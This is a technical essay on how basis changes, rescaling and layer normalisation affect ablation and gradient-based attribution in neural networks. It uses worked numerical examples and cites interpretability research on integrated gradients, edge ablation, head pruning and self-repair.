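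Rescaling a coordinate does not by itself change what its ablation does to the original network, because doubling y_k doubles a_k and halves b_k, which leaves the subtracted vector b_k (a_k·x) the same. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) rotates to the principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and then rotates again. The second rotation, because it follows the rescaling, generally makes the writing directions oblique. The method also drops directions that have almost no variance or no influence on the next layer, and maps back with a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none). An ablation then translates exactly only if the dropped directions carried nothing that mattered.

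### What depends on the basis and on the origin

Ablating a whole subspace is safer than ablating single directions. To remove the subspace spanned by several of the q_k, a researcher subtracts all the terms q_k (q_k·x) at once. Their sum is the part of x inside the subspace, so rotating these q_k among themselves doesn't change it. A finding that a behaviour needs a particular three-dimensional subspace therefore holds under any rotation within that subspace. In an oblique basis, the result of the ablation depends only on the subspace spanned by the removed writing directions and the one spanned by the remaining writing directions.

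A ranking of single directions, however, can change with the basis. In the first table, the original coordinates contribute 3 and −1 to the readout and the rotated coordinates contribute 0 and 2, where a coordinate's contribution is how much the readout falls when that coordinate is zeroed. Both pairs add up to 2 only because the readout is linear.

With a nonlinear readout, even the total of the single-coordinate effects can change. Let x = (1, 1), and let the next layer compute x₁ + x₂ but cap the result at 1. Zeroing either original coordinate alone has no effect, while zeroing both reduces the output from 1 to 0. In the rotated basis, x is (1.41, 0), and zeroing the first coordinate alone reduces the output to 0. A search that scores coordinates one at a time would discard both coordinates in the original basis but keep the first in the rotated basis.

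*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) analyses the same problem for two edges that enter one component. If u is the component's input, L(u) the resulting behaviour, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ the changes that the two ablations make to u, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects is

```
L(u + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − L(u + Δ₁) − L(u + Δ₂) + L(u)
```

In the capped example this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, the entire output.

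The origin matters for zero ablation. If a researcher measures the coordinates from a point o, so that y = Q(x − o), zeroing y_k gives

```
x' = x − q_k (q_k·(x − o))
```

Zero ablation sets a coordinate to its value at the new basis's origin, o. A rotation leaves the origin where it was, but many methods also centre the data, which moves it. Mean ablation instead sets the coordinate to its value at the average activation x̄. This doesn't depend on the origin, because moving the origin shifts a coordinate and its average by the same amount. Interchange ablation doesn't depend on the origin for the same reason.

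The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the conclusion. Suppose the average activation in the example is (4, 1). Zeroing the second rotated coordinate of (3, 1) removes the whole coordinate and lowers the readout from 2 to 0. Mean ablation removes only the coordinate's departure from the average, which raises the readout to 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the dataset mean before changing basis, so setting a feature to zero in their basis is mean ablation in the original network. If their results are compared with zero ablation of raw neurons, any difference could come from the basis, the replacement value, or both.

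A nonlinear change of variables, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allows, can change the value that mean ablation substitutes. If a variable takes the values 0 and 2 equally often, mean ablation sets it to 1. If the new variable is the cube of the original, mean ablation sets the cube to 4, which sets the original variable to about 1.59.

### Edge ablation, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which ablating whole components cannot show how they are connected. Component A might influence C only through B, or it might influence C directly while B takes A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Ablating the direct connection from A to C can distinguish these arrangements.

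The substitution r − s + s* described earlier isolates such a connection between attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, uses a variant that freezes all other heads so that none of them can relay the change to the receiver.

Features in a new basis usually have no output vector of their own that a later component receives separately. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compute the next layer twice. To ablate the edge from feature j in one layer to feature i in the next, they proceed as follows:

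1. Set feature j to zero, compute the next layer, and save only the value of feature i.
2. Compute the next layer again without the ablation, and save the values of all its other features.
3. Combine the saved values into one vector and run the rest of the network from there.

Removing many edges at once may require a separate pass for each receiving feature, with its own set of zeros, so the number of passes can reach the number of features in the next layer.

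This procedure also has an exact translation. Let f be the original layer, and let α_i and β_i be the reading and writing directions of feature i in the next layer's basis. The original network's next activation vector, normally f(x), becomes

```
f(x) + β_i · ( α_i·f(x − b_j (a_j·x)) − α_i·f(x) )
```

The edge ablation therefore moves the next layer's activation along β_i, by the amount that feature i changes when feature j is missing.

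That is usually not the same as cutting a wire. Consider a linear layer that copies the first coordinate and discards the second, and use the basis q₁, q₂ on both sides:

```
original weights      weights in new basis

  1   0                 0.5   0.5
  0   0                 0.5   0.5
```

The single original connection turns into four. Deleting the one from the second new feature to the first and translating back gives the original layer the weights

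```
  0.75   0.25
 −0.25   0.25
```

The ablation has changed all four original weights and created three connections that weren't there before.

For transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues concatenate the residual stream with the activations of a parallel component before changing basis. A new feature can then depend on both, and an edge between two such features can combine the skip connection with part of the component's computation.

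Whether one variable directly affects another can depend on the choice of variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a logic circuit with four binary inputs. B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ does the same for the last two, and the output C records whether B₁ equals B₂. An equivalent description keeps B₁ but replaces B₂ with a variable D that already holds the final answer, so C just copies D. The two descriptions translate into each other exactly, but they differ in which variable is held fixed when B₁ is changed. Changing B₁ flips C if B₂ is held fixed, but has no effect on C if D is held fixed.

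### States the network never produces

The combined vector in the last step of edge ablation takes one feature from the ablated pass and the rest from the normal pass. The network may never produce these values together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a case in which mixing two states gives a false result. A layer with four activations computes

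```
h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄
```

On every normal input h₁ equals h₂, so their effects on the output cancel and only h₃ and h₄ change it. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1. From this result alone, h₂ seems to carry the decision.

Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. A rotation would also remove the problem in this case. If the new coordinates are the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂ (suitably scaled), the difference is always zero and the layer's output doesn't depend on the sum, so swapping either coordinate between normal states has no effect.

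They also prove that mixing coordinates from two normal states always gives another normal state if and only if the set of normal states contains every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. A disc of radius 1 doesn't, since the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be mixed into (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The coordinates are uncorrelated on a uniformly filled disc, so removing correlations, as principal component analysis does, isn't enough to guarantee that mixtures are normal states.

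The result depends on the basis, because if a square's sides are parallel to the axes, they no longer are after a 45-degree turn. The result shows that some mixture leaves the set, but not that every edge ablation does. Also, part of what an edge ablation mixes comes from an ablated pass and may already be abnormal.

Zero and mean ablation can be criticized for giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, and the same objection applies to many other interventions. Grant and colleagues compared normal and altered activations for three methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values in a learned rotated basis. The altered activations differed measurably from the normal ones for all three. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

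In their worked example of harm, a small ReLU network separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network answer A, as a researcher would hope. For one of the two B activations, however, the answer comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on all normal inputs of either class, so the network isn't reaching A through its normal computation.

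Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that the technique is common and seems to work in practice. This reply is weak because an ablation can produce the expected output through a pathway that normal inputs never use.

A better reply is interchange ablation, which takes its replacement values from real runs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this measures the average effect of inserting many real activations, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of inserting their average. If a coordinate is −1 or 1 equally often and the next layer takes its absolute value, mean ablation inserts 0 and changes the result, but interchange ablation doesn't. Interchange ablation reduces the problem of abnormal activations but doesn't remove it, because values that are normal separately can still form an abnormal vector.

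Another reply is that the harm depends on the claim being made. If the next weight matrix maps the abnormal part of a vector to zero, that part cannot affect the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call this harmless for claims about the layer as a whole, but warn that it can mislead someone who interprets individual weights, because each weight's contribution changes.

If the translation between bases is exact, the ablated vector is abnormal in the new basis exactly when its counterpart is abnormal in the original one, so the change of basis doesn't cause the problem by itself. Geiger and colleagues note that exact transformations can cover interventions outside the normal range. The measured effect then shows how the original network responds to the corresponding vector, but we need more evidence to show that the network works the same way on ordinary inputs.

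For that evidence, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered activations lie from normal ones, checking which ReLU units switch on, and repeating the ablation in different contexts. They also tried training learned bases on closeness to normal activations instead of on behaviour. On synthetic data this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%, though they caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They recommend repeating the ablation because its side effects can appear in some contexts and not others. In an extension of their ReLU example, the altered activation gives class A until a context variable passes 0.75, and then class C, which normally requires at least 1. Finding all such cases would mean testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible.

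## How attribution scores change with the basis

A coordinate's attribution score is usually the product of how far the coordinate is from a reference value and how strongly the output responds to it. Both factors depend on the basis. After a linear change of basis, the scores still add up to the same total, but the total is divided differently among the coordinates.

### Gradients at a point and along a line

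Let f be a number that the network computes from an activation vector x, such as the difference between two logits. The simplest score is gradient times activation:

```
score_k = x_k · ∂f/∂x_k
```

This score is the attribution-patching formula with zero as the comparison value, so it estimates how much f would fall if x_k were set to zero. It has the same errors as attribution patching. Modified gradient rules, such as RelP's, try to reduce these errors.

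A gradient at one point can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x' to x:

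```
IG_k = (x_k − x'_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_k (x' + t(x − x')) dt
```

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in f.

Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x'). By the chain rule, f changes along the straight line from x' to x at the rate Σ (x_k − x'_k) · ∂f/∂x_k, and integrating that rate from one end to the other gives the total change.

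Gradient times activation has no such guarantee. It agrees with integrated gradients if the baseline is zero and f(tx) = t f(x) along the line from zero to x, because the gradient is then constant along that line. A ReLU layer without constant terms has this property, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it to skip the integral. They also skip the integral for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, where they find the approximation good enough.

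When a function has a constant term, gradient times activation can give scores that don't sum to the function's output. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the output is 2 but the score is 3. Treating the constant as one more coordinate with a baseline of zero gives it a score of −1, so the scores sum to 2.

### The same product in three bases

Take a change of basis y = Cx with reading directions a_k and writing directions b_k. The new coordinate's distance from its baseline is a_k·(x − x'). Increasing y_k moves x along b_k, so the derivative of f with respect to y_k is b_k·∇f. A straight line in the old coordinates is also straight in the new ones. If ḡ is the average gradient along that line, the new score is therefore

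```
IG_k = (a_k·(x − x')) · (b_k·ḡ)
```

Summing these scores over k gives (x − x')·ḡ, the same total as in the original basis. The same holds for gradient times activation, with the gradient at x in place of ḡ and zero in place of x'. For a rotation, a_k and b_k both equal q_k.

Let f = x₁x₂, with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which averages to (0.5, 1.5) along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the first coordinate and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 to the second.

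Now rotate by 45 degrees, with y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The same function becomes

```
f = (y₁² − y₂²) / 2
```

The point has coordinates (2.83, 1.41), and the average gradient is (1.41, −0.71). The scores are now 4 and −1, which again add up to 3. The table adds a third basis, whose first axis points along x.

| Basis | Coordinates of x | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Fall in f when one coordinate is zeroed |
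|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (2.83, 1.41) | 8 and −2 | 4 and −1 | 4 and −1 |
| First axis along x | (3.16, 0) | 6 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

All the rows are correct. In the original basis, the two coordinates matter only jointly, since zeroing either one removes the whole product. Integrated gradients split this joint effect equally between them. In the 45-degree basis, f is a sum of one term for each coordinate, so there is no joint effect to split, and integrated gradients match the ablations exactly. Gradient times activation matches the ablations in the original basis instead, because f is linear in each original coordinate separately.

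Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derive a rule that explains the split. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divide a product of powers among its coordinates in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the first coordinate gets 100/101 and the second gets 1/101. The Shapley value, an older method from game theory, would give them half each. For x₁x₂, the exponents are equal, so each coordinate gets half. After the rotation, the function consists of two squares, each attributed entirely to one coordinate.

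Rotating the basis can change the scores only within limits. If T is the total of the scores and L is the length of x − x' times the length of ḡ, the score of any unit direction lies between (T − L)/2 and (T + L)/2. In the example, T is 3 and L is 5, so the limits are −1 and 4, and the 45-degree basis reaches both. Scores in an oblique basis have no such limits. With basis vectors (1, 0) and (−17, 1), for instance, they are 10 and −7.

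The score of a whole subspace is more stable than the score of a single coordinate, because the sum of several rotated coordinates' scores depends only on the subspace they span. The same is true of the effect of ablating those coordinates together.

Attributions on a single prompt are weak evidence for a basis. For any one input, some rotation puts the entire total attribution on one coordinate, and another spreads it evenly over all d coordinates. Someone who chooses the basis after seeing the prompt can therefore always get a short list of large scores. Such a list is informative only if one fixed basis gives short lists on many prompts.

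### Five axioms

Researchers often defend integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution method should have. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post based on the work on the Local Interaction Basis, adapts four standard ones to a source layer and a target variable in a later layer:

- Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the target from the source layer by the same function, the scores are the same in both.
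- Completeness: the scores add up to the target's value, measured from the baseline.
- Sensitivity: a coordinate on which the target does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two targets are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

When the basis of the target layer changes, each new target coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so by linearity its attribution scores are the same weighted sum of the old scores. Linearity gives no such rule for a change of basis in the source layer, which is what changed the shares in the example.

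For the source layer, the post adds a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations. Under this axiom, if only the first coordinate of the activation vector is nonzero in some orthonormal basis, then in that basis "the first component should receive the full attribution" and every other component should receive zero. A footnote specifies that activations are measured relative to the baseline.

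Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, as the last row of the table illustrates. But the axiom is narrower than its name suggests. It fixes the scores in one special basis and doesn't require them to agree in any others, so it allows scores of 1.5 and 1.5 in one basis and 4 and −1 in another.

The special basis also differs for every input. In the discussion under the post, a team member points out that on a single data point, the relevant direction is always that of the activation vector. Treating each such vector as a feature would be "clearly nonsense", so the team looks for directions that the network reuses across a dataset.

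Summarizing the scores over a dataset requires averaging, which brings back some of the dependence on the basis. Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square of the scores so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. They acknowledge that the averaged scores no longer satisfy completeness. The total of the averaged scores also depends on the basis. With (3, 1) as the only data point, the root mean square just removes the signs, and the scores add up to 3 in the original basis but to 5 after the 45-degree rotation.

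### Are integrated gradients the only method that qualifies?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies all five axioms. Their argument starts from path methods, which integrate the gradient along a curve from the baseline to x, not necessarily a straight line. According to their post, a theorem Friedman published in 2004 shows that the four standard axioms allow only path methods with monotone curves, on which no coordinate reverses direction, and weighted averages of such methods. They then claim that the fifth axiom rules out every curve except the straight line.

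Friedman's theorem doesn't cover neural networks, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*. The theorem is about sharing a project's cost among participants. It assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a coordinate grows. Without those assumptions, a curve that turns back also satisfies the four axioms. Some of these curves give negative scores for a function that never falls, which no average of monotone curves can do.

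The proposed fix is another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If f never falls as the coordinates move from the baseline to their actual values, no score may be negative. Whether a score violates this axiom also depends on the basis. The product x₁x₂ never falls as x₁ and x₂ grow from zero, so a negative score would violate the axiom in the original basis. In the 45-degree basis, f falls as y₂ grows, so the score of −1 is allowed.

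The fifth axiom has a separate problem. Taken literally, it doesn't rule out any monotone path method. It is about what a method does when applied in the special basis, where only one coordinate differs from its baseline. A monotone path can't move any of the other coordinates, so every monotone path method gives the full score to that one.

The Shapley value is a counterexample because it averages over monotone paths that change one coordinate at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues report that for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give the entire value of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each coordinate one half. In a basis with one axis along (1, 3), both methods give 1 to that axis and 0 to the other.

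The post's proof sketch relies on the stronger condition that the curve stays fixed in activation space while the coordinate axes rotate. A curve that leaves the straight line must then make a detour in some perpendicular direction, and the sketch constructs a function for which that detour gets a positive score. With this condition and non-decreasing positivity, the claim looks right as far as a sketch can show, but the five axioms as stated don't imply it.

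Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients are unique under other sets of axioms. In one theorem, they are the only monotone path method that meets two conditions: interchangeable coordinates with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores, and rescaling or shifting one coordinate, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. The other theorems replace these conditions with others, such as the rule for products of powers. None of the theorems involves a rotation, so they support using integrated gradients in a given basis but don't help choose the basis. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

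Completeness is also disputed. One commenter under the Apollo Research post rejects it as a requirement and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. The product example gives this objection some support, because zeroing either original coordinate lowers the output by the full 3, but completeness prevents both from having a score of 3. Another commenter replies that scores without some bound of this kind hardly count as attributions.

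The post says that the team also has no principled way to choose a baseline. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, the scores don't add up across layers, because feeding one layer's average into the next usually doesn't produce the next layer's average.

### Inputs and hidden coordinates

Implementation invariance guarantees that rewriting a network in a new basis leaves attributions to the network's inputs unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues state the axiom for networks that give equal outputs on all inputs, and such networks share their input coordinates, for example the pixels of an image.

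A network and its rotated copy compute the same function of the input, but the parts after the rotated hidden layer compute different functions of that layer's coordinates. In the example, one computes x₁x₂ and the other computes (y₁² − y₂²)/2. Implementation invariance requires equal scores only when the functions are the same, so it doesn't favour scores of 1.5 and 1.5 for x₁ and x₂ over 4 and −1 for y₁ and y₂.

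A hidden-layer attribution therefore depends on both the network and the basis. Two researchers can apply the same method to the same layer of the same model, on the same prompt, and correctly report different scores because they use different bases. As with ablation, they need to state an oblique basis in full, because one vector's score can depend on the others. In the product example, the basis vector (1, 0) scores 1.5 when the second vector is (0, 1), 1 when the second is (1, 1), and 0 when the second is (3, 1).

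### Gradients with respect to weights

Some methods score components by the size of the gradient alone, taken with respect to their weights. These scores can change even without any mixing of coordinates. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, audits them by rewriting a trained model without changing the function it computes, checking that the outputs match, and comparing the scores and the decisions based on them.

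The main rewriting multiplies an attention head's query weights by a positive number c and divides its key weights by c. As explained earlier, this leaves the attention scores unchanged. The gradient for the query weights shrinks by the factor c, and the gradient for the key weights grows by the same factor. If a and b are the original squared gradient norms of the two matrices, the head's combined score S satisfies

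```
S² = a/c² + b·c²
```

Since b is positive, S grows without limit as c does. Kim proves that one can therefore give the heads any ranking without changing the function, provided each head has its own c and all the gradients involved are nonzero. One can leave the weights of the lowest-ranked head unchanged, choose c for the next head so that its score is higher, and continue up the list.

Kim ran 66 such audits on individual layers of text classifiers trained for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In the median audit, the original and rewritten models shared only one of their three top-ranked heads. Ranking heads by ablation instead gave both models the same top three in every audit.

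These differences can greatly affect pruning. Kim removed the 15% of heads with the lowest scores from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The original and rewritten versions made the same predictions before pruning, and their rankings selected 18 of the same 22 heads for removal. Removing the heads chosen from the original weights left an accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, while removing those chosen from the rewritten weights left 94.84%. The original weights gave the worse choice, so there is no reason to trust a ranking more because it comes from the coordinates that training happened to produce.

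This was the largest gap among 14 audits that pruned heads across a whole model, and Kim chose the scales deliberately. The public models Kim checked needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to equalise the paired matrices. Even mild rescaling, however, produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points on a task about whether two sentences are paraphrases, compared with less than one point on film reviews.

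Kim proposes several remedies:

- Ablate each head and measure the effect on the output.
- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal norms before taking gradients.
- Multiply each gradient norm by the norm of the weights it belongs to, so that c cancels.
- For a product of two matrices, use a score that stays the same under any invertible change of basis in the space between them.

The two remedies based on norms handle rescaling but not a general change of basis. The score for matrix products handles both, but it rates the product as a whole rather than individual coordinates. Kim also notes that a stable score isn't necessarily useful, since it can lead to the same harmful choice of heads to remove in both versions of a model.

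Kim's ranking theorem doesn't carry over to gradient times activation or to integrated gradients. Doubling an activation coordinate halves its gradient, so their product stays the same. In the product example, measuring x₁ in units half the size changes its value from 3 to 6 and its average gradient from 0.5 to 0.25, so the score is still 1.5. Activation attributions can change when the new basis mixes coordinates.

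One of Kim's results concerns mixing coordinates in LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. BA stays the same under any invertible change of basis in the small space between B and A, but Kim proves that deleting one coordinate of that space can change BA by any amount above a fixed minimum, depending on the basis. Calling a coordinate unimportant therefore means little unless the researcher justifies the choice of basis.

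### Comparing gradients between layers

Raw gradients with respect to activations can also mislead when researchers compare layers. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studies the Jacobian lens, which uses a matrix J of derivatives, averaged over many inputs, to summarise how the final residual stream responds to the stream at an earlier layer.

Suppose someone doubles the residual stream from layer 20 onwards. The normalisation layers remove the factor of two, so the logits stay the same. But the final stream doubles while the stream at layer 19 doesn't change, so the matrix J for layer 19 doubles. The matrix for layer 20 stays the same, because the stream at layer 20 and the final stream both double.

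Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model. The largest change in any logit was 0.000014, which is rounding error. The average diagonal entry of J was multiplied by 2.0000 at layer 19 and by 1.0000 at layer 20, as predicted. The test needed 32-bit arithmetic because 16-bit rounding alone caused a drift of about 3%.

The rewritten network has a slightly different architecture, because its skip connection needs an extra multiplication where the scale changes, but it computes the same function. The raw size of J is therefore not evidence that one layer matters more to the output than another. Scaling the stream by the same factor at every layer would not have exposed this problem, because it leaves J unchanged.

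Mazaheri therefore excludes measures based on the size of J, and instead multiplies J by the activation, applies the model's final normalisation, and checks how highly a given token ranks in the result. In the doubling test, this ranking measure changed by at most 0.000004. Gradient times activation is similarly unaffected, because doubling the stream halves the gradient of a logit with respect to it.

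## How layer normalisation links components that look separate

Two components can write to perpendicular directions of the residual stream and still affect each other, because a normalisation layer divides both contributions by a number that depends on both. Ablating one component therefore changes how strongly later layers respond to the other. Rotating the basis does not remove this link, which affects gradients as well as ablations.

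### One scale for all contributions

Once the linear parts of LayerNorm or RMSNorm are in the neighbouring weights, only division by the normalisation scale s remains. If the stream x is a sum of contributions c₁ + c₂ + ..., and a later layer reads it with a weight vector w, the readout (leaving out ε) is

```
w·n(x) = (w·c₁)/s + (w·c₂)/s + ...      with s = √(‖x‖²/d)
```

Each term is called the direct effect of one component. The terms look independent, but s depends on the length of the whole sum.

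Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the readout adds the two normalised coordinates.

| Run | Stream | Scale | Direct effect of A | Direct effect of B | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, 4) | 3.536 | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.980 |
| B ablated | (3, 0) | 2.121 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |
| A ablated | (0, 4) | 2.828 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

B has a direct effect of 1.131, but ablating it lowers the readout by only 0.566. Removing B shrinks the normalisation scale, which raises A's direct effect from 0.849 to 1.414 and offsets half of the loss, although A writes the same vector as before. Ablating A also lowers the readout by 0.566, so by ablation the two components appear equally important, even though B's direct effect is a third larger.

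A component can change the readout even when its direct effect is zero. Suppose we add a component C that writes (4, −4). Its coordinates cancel in the readout, so it has no direct effect. But adding C changes the stream to (7, 0) and raises the scale to 4.950, which lowers the readout from 1.980 to 1.414.

How much an ablation changes the scale depends on how the component c lines up with the rest of the stream:

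```
‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖c‖² − 2 c·(x − c)
```

Removing a component c shortens the stream unless c points strongly enough against the rest. A single coordinate in a rotated basis is perpendicular to all the others, so zeroing it when it is nonzero always shrinks the scale that normalisation divides by and amplifies everything else. If the coordinate holds 4% of the stream's squared length, the amplification is 2%. The effect is much larger in a circuit test that zeroes many coordinates at once. If the remaining coordinates hold half of the squared length, normalisation multiplies them by 1.41.

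Edge ablation has the same problem. The component that receives the ablated edge normalises an altered vector, which usually has a different length. Normalisation then rescales the contributions of all the other edges into that component by the same factor, although the researcher meant to change only one edge.

### The derivative along the activation vector

To see what this does to gradient methods, we need the Jacobian of n, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. The derivative of s with respect to x_j is x_j/(d s), so the quotient rule gives

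```
∂n_i/∂x_j = δ_ij/s − x_i x_j/(d s³)
```

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since d s² = ‖x‖², the whole matrix is

```
J = (1/s)(I − x̂ x̂ᵀ)      with x̂ = x/‖x‖
```

The first term divides a small change by the scale, as if the scale were fixed. The second removes the part of the change that lies along x. So Jx = 0, because lengthening x doesn't change n(x). (With ε, Jx is xε/s³, which is usually negligible.) For the full LayerNorm, the derivative is also zero along the all-ones direction.

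In the example with A and B, the gradient of the readout at (3, 4) is (0.045, −0.034). Gradient times activation gives A a score of 0.136 and B a score of −0.136. The two scores cancel because wᵀJx is always zero, whatever the readout. B's score has the opposite sign to both its direct effect and its ablation effect. The gradient is correct for small changes, since the readout is largest when both coordinates are equal and a little more of B lowers it, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing B altogether.

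A single dominant direction can get a gradient-times-activation score near zero. Suppose the stream is (10, 1) and the readout is the first normalised coordinate, which is 1.407. Zeroing the first stream coordinate removes the entire readout, but that coordinate's gradient times activation is only 0.014, about 1% of the readout.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline restore the correct total, but they don't divide it among components in a stable way. Nearly all of the readout's change happens very close to zero, where ε matters. In the example with A and B, B's score is 0.22 if ε is 0.00001 and 0.06 if ε is 0.000001, although changing ε in this way barely affects the model's output at (3, 4).

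*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary gradients underestimate components because they include the compensating change in the normalisation scale. The effect of the vanishing derivative in real models is less clear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with actual patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and of a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The estimates were no more accurate in the version without LayerNorm, though they should have been if the vanishing derivative were the main source of error. The average improvement over a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

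This may be because they swapped activations between similar prompts. The difference between two vectors of equal length and similar direction is mostly perpendicular to both, so it has only a small component along the direction in which the derivative vanishes. The vanishing derivative is more likely to affect gradient times activation, which compares a component with zero.

Baroni and colleagues suspect other nonlinearities. Edin and colleagues describe a plausible one, the attention softmax, which also divides by a shared total. If two tokens each get half of a head's attention and have the same value vector, lowering one token's attention score only moves weight to the other. The head's output stays the same, so the gradient for each score is zero, even though lowering both scores together could change the output.

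### Three separate problems

Researchers can easily confuse three claims about normalisation:

| Problem | Example | Do rotations solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation can block an exact rewriting | Stretching one coordinate changes the scale by a factor that depends on the input | Yes, once LayerNorm has been converted to RMSNorm |
| Normalisation can distort an ablation | Ablating B costs 0.566, although its direct effect is 1.131 | No |
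| Normalisation can make a gradient estimate wrong | B gets a score of −0.136 | No |

Since rotations preserve length, ablating B still causes a drop of 0.566 in any rotated basis, and the gradient score for its whole contribution is still −0.136. Proving that a rotated network computes the same function as the original therefore doesn't make its ablations or gradients easier to interpret.

The second and third problems can also occur separately. In the (10, 1) example, the ablation gives exactly the direct effect, 1.407, and only the gradient is wrong. For the opposite case, suppose one component writes (2.7, 3.6) and the others together write (0.3, 0.4). The first component supplies 90% of the sum of the normalised coordinates, a direct effect of 1.782. But the remaining vector points in the same direction, so normalisation restores the readout after the ablation. The gradient and the ablation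 both give the component a score of zero instead of 1.782.

The drop of 0.566 correctly describes how the network responds to losing B. It is misleading only as a measure of how much B contributed in the intact run.

### Self-repair through the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation in trained models. They ablated individual attention heads and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, computed with the original scale. They call the difference self-repair. For a head whose output goes only to the final normalisation layer, the change in the logit is

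```
Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · ΔDE
```

S and S' are the scales before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example with A and B, S/S' is 1.667, so ablating B gives 0.667 × 1.980 − 1.667 × 1.131 = −0.566, as before.

The first term multiplies the whole logit, not just the head's share of it, so a small change in scale can matter. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit difference of 10 between two tokens. They consider a head's direct effect significant if it exceeds about 1, so 0.2 is not negligible.

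They examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under interchange ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Their explanation is that a head with a strong direct effect tends to write in a similar direction to other components. On this account, removing its output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore the length.

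In this model, the attention and MLP layers of each block run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows the last attention heads. Any self-repair of those heads must therefore come from a change in the normalisation scale. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive.

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The estimate is rough because it covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and because they limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, as the raw ratios were often extreme. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists. In their discussion, they also describe it as up to 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity, so we can't use it to determine how much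 of the total compensation comes from normalisation. Much of the remaining compensation came from MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less once the head is removed.

Repair through the normalisation scale follows from the arithmetic of division. It does not require the explanation that Rushing and Nanda first assumed, that models repair themselves on purpose.

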